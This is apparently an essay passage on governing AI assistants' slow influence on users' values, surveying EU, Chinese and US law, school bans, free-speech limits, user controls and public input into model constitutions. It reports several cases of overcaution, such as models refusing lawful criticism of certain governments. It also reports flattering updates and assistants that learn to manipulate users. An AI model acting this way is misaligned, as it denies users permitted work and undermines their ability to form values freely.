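The general ban, in Article 5(1)(a), covers only systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, which means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision and so leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

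The European Commission interprets parts of the ban broadly in its guidelines, which do not bind the courts. Under the guidelines, the ban can cover a general-purpose chatbot. It can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, because a system may learn to manipulate people from its training data or from the human feedback used to train it. The Commission also recognises that subliminal techniques can affect how people form values and opinions, as well as what they buy.

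A slow shift in values would almost certainly still escape the law. An assistant might, for example, mention family loyalty slightly less often than it used to. Leaving something out is rarely deception, although the Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include "misdirection", which draws attention to one thing to stop people noticing another. A prosecutor would also have to identify a decision that a user would not otherwise have made. If the user's sense of duty had changed over ten years of conversations, no particular decision would stand out.

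The harm requirement is harder to meet. The Commission concentrates on physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and caring less about one's family is not obviously any of these. A lawyer could point to other factors the Commission considers relevant, such as cumulative effects, the number of people affected and whether the harm is reversible. But the Commission also requires the effect on individuals to be material and significant in every case. A shift of half a point fails that requirement even if it affects millions of people. The Commission adds that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

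The Act also exempts lawful persuasion. The Commission describes this as appealing to reason and emotion while being open about the system's objectives, giving accurate information and helping people evaluate it. Few assistants tell users why they raised one consideration and left out another. Much of what they do therefore falls short of this standard, but the Act permits it because it isn't the kind of manipulation the Act prohibits.

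Children have somewhat more protection. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic situation. It does not require proof that the system impaired an informed decision, but it still requires significant harm. The Commission mentions that services that keep children dependent could help to shape children's values and beliefs.

European legislators have added to the list of bans. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) describes a ban on AI-generated sexual imagery of people who have not consented, which took effect on 2 December. An investigator can point to such an image and the person in it, but has no comparable item or person to point to when values change over a decade.

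### ChatGPT as a search engine

Another European law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large online services to look for risks to society and reduce them. The European Commission made ChatGPT subject to these duties on 31 August 2026 by designating it a very large online search engine. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function alone has 159.1 million.

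The duties begin in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI will have to assess and mitigate risks including those to minors, physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights and elections. These duties suit slow changes in values much better than Article 5 does, because the company must examine risks across its whole service and nobody has to identify a victim of a single bad decision. Changes in values are not a separate risk category, but some would affect elections or the well-being of minors.

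It is less clear whether the duties cover ordinary conversation. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the designation covers ChatGPT's retrieval of information but not its conversation. She adds that being labelled a platform would have given OpenAI a liability shield. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think there is a case for counting the chat function among the "related systems" that OpenAI must also assess.

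ChatGPT can answer the woman's question about her brother without searching the web, so on Stan's reading the law doesn't cover that conversation, even though it is the one most likely to affect her values. On the wider reading, OpenAI would have to consider the combined effect of many such conversations on its users.

The law could improve measurement under either reading. Vetted researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks and check whether the company's remedies work. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using the same right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter* (Badouard, 2026) describes how French and European regulators have been recruiting data specialists to develop ways of auditing chatbots. The first round of France's presidential election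 is on 18 April 2027, only about three months after OpenAI's duties begin.

### China's rules on human-like AI

China has gone further than Europe in regulating how an AI system relates to its users. Five government bodies published the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and the rules took effect on 15 July.

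China's rules on AI companion bots apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. Providers must remind users to take a break after more than two hours of continuous use and show a pop-up when a user appears dependent (Xinhua, *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots*, 2026). The rules also ban virtual romantic partners and virtual relatives for minors (Sixth Tone, *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*, 2026).

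The Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社 reports in *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) that China's rules on humanlike AI services prohibit providers from making it a goal to control users' psychology or replace their social contact. Read literally, this could cover a deliberate effort to change people's values slowly, and a regulator would not need to show harm. It would not cover an accidental shift, because the prohibition applies only to providers' goals.

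The rules cover less than their wording suggests. When the draft appeared, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that much would depend on whether it covered only companion chatbots or virtually all chatbots. The final rules exclude question-and-answer services, work assistants and educational tools unless they involve sustained emotional interaction. They would therefore cover a persona that someone talks to every night, but probably not a chatbot that someone asks a single question about taxes.

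Companies reacted before the rules took effect. Chen (2026) reported in *Are we human?* on 5 July that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen were disabling customised human-like agents. Law can evidently change a product within weeks, even one used by millions. It can also remove too much, since the agents were presumably not harming some of the people who had built a study partner or a patient listener.

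A government may want such a law to do more than protect users. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026) lists the prohibited activities, which include excessive flattery, induced emotional dependence and manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions. The list begins with content that endangers national security or incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. The regulation that protects Chinese users from AI flattery therefore also denies them access to AI that criticises their government.

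### Companion chatbots in American states

American states have passed narrower laws. Since November 2025, New York has required companion services to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. The services must also remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues.

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, has similar provisions for people at risk of suicide. Operators that know a user is a minor must remind the user every three hours to take a break, and must take measures against sexually explicit material. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

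California defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. That could include a general assistant with a good memory, though the law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity.

Neither law deals with a slow shift in values. Legislators wrote them mainly to prevent suicide, the sexual exploitation of minors and confusion about whether users are talking to a person. Reminding the woman every three hours that she is talking to a machine would not tell her which considerations the machine had left out. The reminders may still slow the shift slightly if they shorten conversations. The enforcement provisions would also suit a broader duty if a legislature wrote one.

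### Schools, and a limit on capability

Governments can also take the blunter approach of slowing the change by keeping people away from AI assistants. In September 2026, New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest American school districts, announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026).

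In terms of the five factors, the bans reduce how many young people use assistants and how often. They apply only during school hours and do not change how an assistant answers a fourteen-year-old in the evening. Questions about friendship or God may come up more often at home than in class.

The evidence behind the bans mostly concerns learning. In *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026), Education Week described a Stanford University review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Because the effect on learning is still uncertain after so many papers, nobody can say with confidence what a ban will do for values.

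A moratorium can still be reasonable if researchers use the time to study its effects. They could follow students in Los Angeles and in a comparable city without a ban, asking both groups every few months about their values and whom they turn to for advice. Without such research, the districts will have learned little by the time they lift the bans.

The SAFE AI Act, proposed by members of Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast the capabilities of AI models grow. It is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

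Capability is what a model can do, such as write software or plan an attack on a computer network. Influence is how much using the model changes people's beliefs and values. Either can change without the other. The flattering update to GPT-4o did not make the model much more capable, and a limit on capability would not cover most of the dials that Morrin and colleagues describe. A model could also become much better at mathematics without changing what anyone thinks about family loyalty.

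An AI assistant's capability still affects how much it changes people's values. More capable assistants attract more users, and some capabilities, such as finding the argument most likely to persuade a particular person, directly increase an assistant's influence. Limiting capability might therefore slow value change to some extent, but it would also delay unrelated medical and scientific uses. The bill's drafters may consider that delay justified for safety, but it is a large sacrifice for a slower change in values.

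A law limiting influence might require a company to test any change to a widely used default on volunteers, publish how far their views moved, and give the public a few weeks' notice before release. A stricter law could forbid a release that moved the volunteers' average view by more than a set number of points. None of the laws described here does either. The stricter law would treat good and bad influence alike, so it would block an assistant that talked many people out of a baseless hatred. Publishing the results avoids this problem, because readers can judge the direction of the shift for themselves.

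### When governments want to shape the answers

The case for government limits assumes a government that wants to protect how people form values. Many governments would rather influence the values themselves, and they could use the powers needed for protection to do so.

On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. He told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that developers should keep out of a model's answers. The order lets vendors meet part of the requirement by disclosing, for instance, their system prompts.

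The order's defenders can say that the government is acting as a customer, and that Trump said he was not eager to regulate models in the private market. A government department may reasonably want neutral software. But a company that sells the same model to everybody has a reason to adjust it for everybody. The order's definition of neutrality is also not very neutral, because it singles out one side's doctrine.

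Pressure from other governments may already affect what assistants will write. In July 2026 the Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that Meta set up to review its content decisions, published a study of ten commercial language models from companies including Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. The board devised seven requests for political criticism, such as a pamphlet, a limerick or reasons to join a protest. It sent them to the models in English, as a user in Australia, and varied the government being criticized.

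The models were much more willing to criticise the authorities of Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States than those of Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, where the law restricts such criticism. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the example of Claude, which wrote pamphlets against Trump and King Charles III. It declined to write one against Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader, although Australians may lawfully criticise all five.

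The board could not determine why. It suggested that the models might have absorbed biases from their training data, or that companies might have weighed their legal risks. If companies fear liability, a new law that makes them liable for vaguely defined influence could produce more refusals of the same kind. If the training data is responsible, governments can affect an assistant without regulating AI, by controlling what people publish.

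Some evidence supports the second explanation. Researchers at American universities reported in Nature in May 2026 that models built in the United States could take on foreign governments' controls through training data in other languages that those governments had influenced. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it answered that people do not generally consider it one, but when they asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on how one defines democracy. They found no evidence that governments had intended to influence chatbots, according to the ABC News report.

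Even if democratic governments stayed out of AI policy, governments would still influence the answers AI assistants give. The Oversight Board wants companies to examine how their models affect human rights and correct any problems they find, and a legislature could make that compulsory. The danger depends largely on what power the law gives officials. They could do great harm with the authority to approve an assistant's defaults, but little with a rule that companies must announce when they change one.

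### Whether an assistant's answer is speech

In the United States, if an assistant's answers are speech under the First Amendment, the government can almost never restrict them for the views they express.

The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot's output is speech came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI app after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed her reasoning.

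A company like OpenAI or Anthropic could make a stronger First Amendment claim than Character.AI's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and arrangement of other people's posts as the platform's own expression. The majority left open whether this applies to algorithms that respond only to user behavior, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a decision a company hands over to AI would still be expressive. A developer that trains its model to follow a written constitution can point to human choices about what the model should say, so a document that shows the public a company's values may also help the company resist regulation.

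Supporters of regulation reply that rules can govern an assistant's design, or require disclosure, without restricting the views it expresses. There is some precedent for this in the Supreme Court's January 2025 decision upholding the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The Court applied a less demanding test because the government's concern about data collection did not depend on what anyone posted. By the same reasoning, a state could probably defend a limit on how long an assistant stores personal memories, or a required reminder after three hours of use, more easily than a rule about what the assistant may say on abortion.

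Courts have also long let governments require businesses to state plain facts about their products, much as political advertisers must say who paid for an advertisement. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law requiring social platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism, because the reports would have forced the companies to express opinions on contested subjects. A law requiring companies to publish the date of every change to a default therefore looks more likely to survive a court challenge than one requiring them to explain an assistant's position on loyalty.

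Several of the dials are hard to place on either side of this line. Requiring assistants to agree less often with users would favour no party or creed, but tone is part of what a speaker communicates, and a court might object to officials prescribing it. A rule requiring companies to publish how far a new default moves people's views would also be hard to write, because someone has to choose the questions, and if officials chose them, they could leave out any whose results they would rather not see.

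## The case for each person setting their own pace

When a company writes a rulebook, or a law makes companies measure their influence, someone other than the person whose values are at stake chooses the rules or the questions. Defenders of individual control think the person herself should decide. They hold that a value belongs to a person only if she can endorse how she came to have it.

Suppose the woman with the dishonest brother comes to believe, after five years of conversations with an assistant, that duties to strangers outrank loyalty to family. The new value is hers if she could look back at what the assistant emphasised and how fast her view changed, and think it a fair way to learn, but not if she would feel tricked, even if the value is a good one.

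However, endorsement alone is too easy a test. Elsa, who came to love jazz in a coercive cult, would probably endorse the cult's methods because the cult taught her to. Defenders therefore need to explain when an endorsement counts.

### Mill's experiments in living

The British philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrain an adult only to prevent harm to others. He feared public opinion as much as law, since custom can dictate how people live even when no law does. Mill thought that a person who lets others choose his plan of life needs only the ability to imitate, and that his judgement weakens because, like a muscle, it grows only with use.

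Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, see a similar danger in AI systems that give moral advice without explaining it. Someone who does the right thing only because an adviser told her to has gained no moral understanding, so if she loses the adviser, she is no better able to judge for herself than before. They call the longer-term risk moral deskilling, and compare it to how constant use of satellite navigation weakens people's sense of direction.

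Mill also valued experiments in living, because when people live differently, others can see how each way of life turns out. Applied to AI, this is an argument against any common pace. If some people consult an assistant about every moral question and others never do, both groups can compare the results in twenty years. A company or government that moved everyone at the same speed would make that comparison impossible.

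Supporters of online-safety rules object that Mill's ideas are out of date in a world with five billion internet users and AI-powered misinformation. Cosmos Institute's *AI doesn’t seek truth, people do* replies that every view shielded from criticism is poorly justified. That reply works better for public argument than for private conversations with an assistant. People can learn from each other's "experiments in living", as Mill called them, only if they can see what each person tried, and nobody can see which of a neighbour's convictions came from an assistant or what settings it was using.

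### Freedom of thought and cognitive liberty

Human rights law gives the individual's claim unusual strength. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, states may limit expression for certain reasons, but they may never interfere with freedom of thought, even in a public emergency. *Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021) was the first comprehensive attempt within the United Nations to work out what this right covers. Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, suggested that the right protects people from having to reveal their thoughts, from being punished for them and from "impermissible alteration" of them.

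Ordinary persuasion is permissible. To distinguish it from manipulation, Shaheed suggests asking whether the person gave free and informed consent, whether a reasonable person would notice the intended influence, and whether the influencer is exploiting greater power. Harm also matters, but some commentators think it makes a violation worse and isn't required for one. Not requiring harm would remove one of the main obstacles to applying Europe's ban on manipulative AI to slow changes in values.

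The woman agreed to receive advice, but she hardly agreed to a particular emphasis within it. She knows that an AI wrote the answer, but not what it left out. When considering power, Shaheed asks whether the recipient can easily change or appeal against the way an influencer promotes one narrative over others, so a setting that let the woman change the assistant's emphasis would count in the company's favour.

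Courts have done very little to define this right. According to Shaheed, the UN Human Rights Committee had decided such claims under other rights, with one possible exception, and the European Court of Human Rights had also avoided the question. Rinaldi (2026), in *Political Manipulation in the Age of Interactive AI*, argues for using the European Convention on Human Rights against chatbots' political influence, which builds up over time and works within a person's own deliberation.

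In *Cultivating cognitive liberty in the age of generative AI* (2023), Nita Farahany, who teaches law and philosophy at Duke University, defends a broader right to cognitive liberty. She defines it as self-determination over our brains and mental experiences. It includes a right to use technologies that change our minds and a right to be free of unwanted interference. In *Will neurotech force us to update human rights?* (Nautilus, 2022), she proposed protecting it by updating the existing rights to privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination.

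The two halves of cognitive liberty restrict different parties. A government that stopped an adult from using an assistant as a moral coach would infringe the first half, and a company that secretly made the coach more persuasive would infringe the second. Farahany still sees a role for government. She wants continuing assessment of generative AI's effects and enforceable legal norms to protect people from manipulation.

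The breadth of cognitive liberty matters because freedom of thought may not cover values. Shaheed reports that Farahany defines "thought" narrowly, as a product of thinking with substantive content, distinct from emotions, inclinations and preferences. A gradual change in how much someone cares about their relatives could fall outside that definition, although other scholars reject the distinction.

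Human rights treaties also primarily bind states, while companies run the assistants. Tech Policy Press' *The battle for cognitive liberty in the age of corporate AI* says that no clear restrictions stop corporations from interfering with mental autonomy. This claim is too strong for Europe, but close to the truth for slow changes in values. *Think Again* (2025), a policy brief from ODIHR, the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, says that states have a positive duty to create an environment that enables free thought. Some of the people Shaheed consulted feared that governments would use such a duty to justify propaganda and re-education. A state could reduce that danger by requiring companies to give users control over their assistants, without specifying what the assistants should say.

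### Questions instead of steering

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), Philipp Koralus, a philosopher who directs an AI laboratory at Oxford, proposes what such an assistant might do. He begins with a dilemma. People who refuse AI help may find modern life too complicated to act effectively in, but people who accept it may end up following priorities that someone else built into the system.

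He sees nudging as an early version of the second danger. A nudge changes what people do without removing any of their options, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. AI could extend nudges to almost any decision and give each person a different one. People would then have no shared experience to criticise in public, whereas everyone sees the same warning label on a sugary drink.

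Koralus would have assistants help people inquire instead. He uses a standard puzzle from introductory philosophy to explain why a view can remain someone's own after outside influence. Suppose you think that knowledge is justified true belief. Someone asks you to imagine looking at your watch at noon and seeing that it shows noon, but the watch is broken. Do you know that it is noon? Most people say no and revise their definition of knowledge. They change their minds using their own judgment, even though someone else raised the question.

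Koralus thinks a judgement should be able to survive an appropriate range of further questions, a state he calls erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek for questioning. Defenders can therefore reply that Elsa's endorsement of the cult counts for little if it depends on her never considering certain questions.

A question can also manipulate people. Koralus imagines ordering dinner in a hurry when the delivery app asks whether he has seen what is most popular in his area. He might choose a dish for fear of missing out, a motive he would reject if he stopped to think. He therefore thinks an assistant should act like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure the student faces the central questions and is content if the student answers them differently.

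Landes and colleagues reach a similar recommendation by separating authority from inspiration. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining, her belief depends on his reliability, but if he points to the window, she can see for herself. Landes and colleagues favour moral advisers that question users rather than telling them what to do, partly because people can learn from questions even when the AI asking them doesn't understand what it is saying.

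But an assistant that asks the woman "What would happen to your brother's children?" directs her attention as effectively as one that states a view, and draws it away from other considerations. Koralus accepts that a tutor's opinions guide which questions the tutor asks. He proposes letting users draw on sets of questions developed by communities they choose to join, with these sets competing in a marketplace. A devout user might then take her questions from her church, and a sceptical one from a humanist society. This gives people real control, although someone who chooses only like-minded questioners may never hear the question that would change her mind.

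There is little evidence yet on how well such assistants work. *Trust by Design* (2026) tested CASELy, a chatbot for social and emotional learning that asks questions and gives no advice. Participants valued keeping ownership of their decisions and felt less afraid of judgement. They rated the experience at 1.50 on a standard questionnaire, compared with 0 in the control group. But the control group had no dialogue, so the difference doesn't show that questions work better than advice. A pleasant experience also doesn't show that people's decisions are their own. Researchers at Koralus's HAI Lab are still investigating whether language models can ask the right questions.

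### What a user could control

In practice, individual control would let a user choose the assistant's persona or moral outlook, stop it from remembering her, ask it for the arguments against her position, have it withhold its view until she has given her own, and take her data to a competitor.

Specialised chatbots already offer a choice of outlook. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) cites Father Justin, a Catholic chatbot, and DigiDan, which imitates the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett's readers could not reliably tell DigiDan's answers from his. Among the general assistants, ChatGPT offers a choice of conversational style, which is different from a choice of moral outlook.

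Without any special setting, a user of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can ask for opposing arguments, or ask the assistant to withhold its view until she has given hers. This works only if she thinks to ask and the assistant complies. But if she gives her opinion first, the assistant may tell her what she wants to hear, so she might do better to write her view down before opening the assistant.

Switching off memory makes it harder for an assistant to tailor its arguments to a user, but it also prevents the assistant from pointing out when she contradicts what she said last spring. Moving her data to a rival would let her keep that history while leaving a company she no longer trusts. This is the hardest control for an individual to obtain alone, because the company losing the customer has to hand over the data in a form its competitor can use. Koralus wants users to own the core of their AI systems,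 with strong privacy and protection against unauthorised changes, but he presents this as a design goal that still faces considerable technical problems.

### An adviser for a lapsed vegetarian

A user with all these controls still has to decide which version of herself the assistant should serve. Lang, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks advisers tailored to one person are better than those that promote a fixed creed, because they can allow for that person's circumstances and growth. But tailored advisers face what he calls the Anchoring Problem.

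Lang gives the example of a lapsed vegetarian staying with a generous host who offers a meat dish. The man asks his AI adviser whether to eat it. An adviser fitted to his present habits would say yes, which would not help him become the person he wants to be. Lang's adviser therefore keeps two models, one of the user as he is and one of the person he aspires to be, and gives advice meant to narrow the gap between them. It reminds the man that he hopes to give up meat.

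The second model is partly guesswork, since that person does not exist yet. The man's idea of his better self may be vague, romanticised or contradictory, and it may change. Suppose he replies that he does not aim to be a vegetarian. The adviser may have misunderstood him, if he only ever wanted to eat more thoughtfully. The man may have changed his mind for good reasons. Or he may still believe that eating meat is wrong and be making excuses because he is tempted by his dinner.

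If an AI adviser insists on a person's original values, which Lang calls "dropping anchor", it may obstruct a genuine change. If it accepts whatever the person says now, which Lang calls "chasing the horizon", it may help them abandon a commitment they will soon want back. Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser asks whether the person ever held the value, what has changed, and whether they have previously met a standard that seemed too demanding. The adviser explains its doubts but never overrules the person, and it doesn't update its models if the evidence is unclear.

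Lang would let the adviser demand more justification for a change that is sudden, large and poorly motivated than for one that is small and easy to explain. This would in effect limit how fast users could change their own values. The adviser would question a whim formed over dinner, but it could miss a drift over several years, even one it had caused, because each step would be small. A religious convert who cannot yet explain her reasons would face the hardest questioning.

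The adviser would also normally favour the values a person has endorsed after reflection. Lang illustrates the problem with this using Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. An adviser who followed Huck's stated principles would have encouraged him to turn Jim in. Lang therefore allows a less settled value to override an endorsed one sometimes, but the adviser still needs some theory of when it should.

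Lang thinks users cannot safely choose that theory for themselves. If the rules for accepting a change of values could also be personalised, the adviser could approve a revision that removed the adviser's own authority to approve it. So even in an assistant built entirely around one person, the developer decides what counts as a real change of mind.

### People who never open the settings

Individual control does little for people who never use it. Koralus notes that some employees stay in a default pension plan because they never look at the paperwork. People who use an AI assistant may find its settings easier to reach than a pension form, but they have less reason to look, especially if they don't notice the assistant's influence.

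Suppose, for illustration, that a conversation moves a user by 0.5 points on the default settings and by 0.1 points on carefully chosen ones. If one user in ten chooses the careful settings, the average shift falls only to 0.46. If the company also reduces the shift under the default to 0.3, the average falls to 0.28, so most of the reduction comes from the company's decision rather than the users' choices.

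Children are a harder problem. Mill limited his principle to adults. The Covenant requires states to respect parents' liberty to educate their children morally according to the parents' own convictions, which suggests that parents should choose the settings. But the Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children freedom of thought too. If a fifteen-year-old who doubts her family's religion asks an assistant about it, parental controls that block the question would protect her from the company but give her parents more power over what she can think about.

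Shaheed suggests judging a digital service's influence on a child differently from a parent's. Unequal power might be the main concern when a service filters what a child sees, whereas a finding against parents might require proof of harm. The UN's Committee on the Rights of the Child has urged governments to prohibit digital practices that manipulate children's freedom of thought. Age is only a rough guide to vulnerability. The Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* lists mental health, circumstances and patterns of use as other reasons the same system can affect people differently.

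One person's settings affect other people. If most of a woman's friends use assistants that treat family loyalty as a prejudice, she will hear that view from her friends whatever her own assistant does. Like the students who wanted to leave TikTok, she cannot make the others change with her.

Mill's defenders have a good answer to part of this objection. People have always changed the moral climate around them by argument and example, and nobody has a right to neighbours whose opinions stay the same. ODIHR says freedom of thought gives no immunity from other people's thoughts. The answer is weaker when a single company's default has moved many neighbours in the same direction, because they are then not really conducting separate experiments in living.

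Advocates of individual control conclude that society needs better defaults and special protection for minors, but that neither requires someone to control the pace for everyone. Companies could avoid some defaults by asking new users to choose, for instance, whether to hear the assistant's opinion before or after giving their own. But asking about every setting would exhaust people, and the order of the options might influence them. For users with no strong preference, Lang suggests an "influentially conservative" default, which could mean that the assistant uses only formal text and states facts in the least biasing way it can.

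Someone still has to decide what that means when the woman asks about her brother. Stating only the tax law might influence her less than discussing loyalty and fairness, but it could also make her question seem mainly about tax. An assistant that declined to discuss the moral side would leave her with the values she already had, including any she picked up from advertising or last year's version of the assistant.

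## The case for citizens deliberating together about the defaults

When a woman asks an assistant about her dishonest brother, it follows the same defaults it uses with millions of other people. Advocates of deliberation think citizens should settle these defaults together, after hearing evidence and listening to people who disagree with them. Companies would still build the assistants, and governments might enforce what the citizens decide.

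The argument starts from the limits of what people can change through their own purchases. A customer can choose a franker assistant, but that won't ensure that other people in her town still take their troubles to a friend first. The students who would have paid to have everyone leave TikTok had the same problem. Elections let people act together, but voters have to weigh AI policy along with taxes, war and the candidates' character. The winners also have their own reasons to care how assistants describe them.

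Sorota, in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, adds that people want good decisions but also want others to recognise them as capable of deciding. In his view, even an AI system that explained itself perfectly would still be imposing its decisions. This matters more for some defaults than others. Few people feel slighted about having no say in the length of an assistant's answers, but many might if they learned that a product team had decided how much family loyalty should count.

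### Communities that decide before they adopt

Amish communities have long made this kind of choice by weighing each new device against the *Ordnung*, their rule of life, before allowing it. Different communities reach different answers. Brian Boyd's *Why We Need Amistics for AI* (The New Atlantis, 2024) takes its title from the novelist Neal Stephenson's word for this practice. In Stephenson's view, all cultures choose their technologies, usually without noticing.

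Boyd thinks people settle such questions more with friends, congregations and school boards than alone or as a species. Parents find it easier to refuse a child a phone when the child's friends don't have one. Similarly, members of a congregation could agree to use assistants for leases and tax forms but to take questions about family duty to one another first, and to review the rule after a year. Because the rule would be public, neighbours could compare the congregation's experience with their own, which they can't do when each person's settings are private.

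Boyd admits that most people, unlike the Amish, have no shared rule to test things against, and he wonders whether even a school district superintendent could have a coherent view of what education is for. He suggests building several AIs, each within one tradition, such as Orthodox Judaism or classical liberalism. A chatbot would decline to answer certain moral questions until the user said which tradition the answer should come from. But a teenager who is leaving her family's religion may not be able to name one, and a close community can pressure members to follow a rule they dislike. A congregation also cannot change the default that everybody else gets.

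### Panels chosen by lot

A citizens' panel can represent a wider public. Organisers select members at random so that the group resembles the population, give them balanced evidence, let them question experts who disagree, and ask for recommendations. Members do not face re-election. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, count more than 1,000 such processes worldwide. One of the best known is Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion, which Sorota credits with a reform that ordinary politics was unlikely to produce. Irish voters repealed the constitutional restriction in May 2018, eighteen months after the assembly began discussing abortion.

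AI companies have begun to sponsor similar events. Meta's forum on generative AI involved 1,545 people, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes a later forum in which 503 people in India and the United States discussed systems that act on a user's behalf. Microsoft and PayPal were among the other companies involved, and Stanford FSI has announced another forum for 2026 with more companies. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll of 202 people across the United States and 52 from Colorado about a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people, rather than on chatbots.

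Companies can ignore what these forums recommend. Experiments at Anthropic and OpenAI went further by connecting public input to the text that guides a model.

### A public constitution for Claude

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked 1,002 American adults to propose principles for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the method. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements, and had to vote on about 30 before adding their own. They cast 38,252 votes in all. After the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, 275 remained. The researchers used voting patterns to sort participants into two opinion groups, A and B, and scored each statement by

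consensus = (estimated share of A who agree) × (estimated share of B who agree)

Multiplying the two groups' shares of agreement protects the smaller group. Suppose group A is twice the size of group B, and 95% of A but only 40% of B support a statement. The statement has 77% support overall but scores only 0.38. The cut-off was 0.723, which a statement reaches if slightly more than 85% of each group agree.

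*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring answers part of this objection, but it doesn't help a minority too small to form its own group. If a religious sect made up 2% of the participants, its members would be counted in group A or B, and a principle they all opposed could still pass.

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. The two texts shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. The public model showed less bias than the Anthropic model in all nine social categories tested, and did about as well in language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public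 model explained the evidence, while the other refused to answer.

Ordinary people can evidently change a model's manner without making it less capable. But nobody measured how either model affected its users' views, or even how faithfully the models followed their principles. The exercise also involved little deliberation, because participants voted on short statements without discussing them in groups or questioning experts. The researchers removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, reasoning that the model couldn't do so. An assistant with access to email could, and the woman's brother would have a strong interest in whether it should.

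Anthropic later added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Company staff led the writing of the January 2026 constitution, although Anthropic also thanks external reviewers for their feedback.

### OpenAI's public reviewers

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on an exercise with about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of at least five sensitive prompts and explained the ranking, rather than proposing rules. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Some of that agreement may come from the model's earlier training on human preference data rather than from the Spec, so the figure may overstate public support for the Spec.

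OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes and decided internally which to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces an adopted change clarifying that ChatGPT may write political content for a broad audience, regardless of the politician or party. OpenAI refused participants' request for more political content tailored to particular audiences because it feared individualised political targeting on a large scale. It postponed another popular request, to allow erotica for consenting adults.

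The public asked for tailored political content, which could have increased the influence of assistants, and OpenAI stopped it. OpenAI may well have been right, because its participants judged answers one at a time, without weighing wider effects such as mass persuasion. Advocates of deliberation can reply that this is why people need evidence and discussion. Still, OpenAI made the final decision, and it never asked participants whether the resulting changes matched what they had meant.

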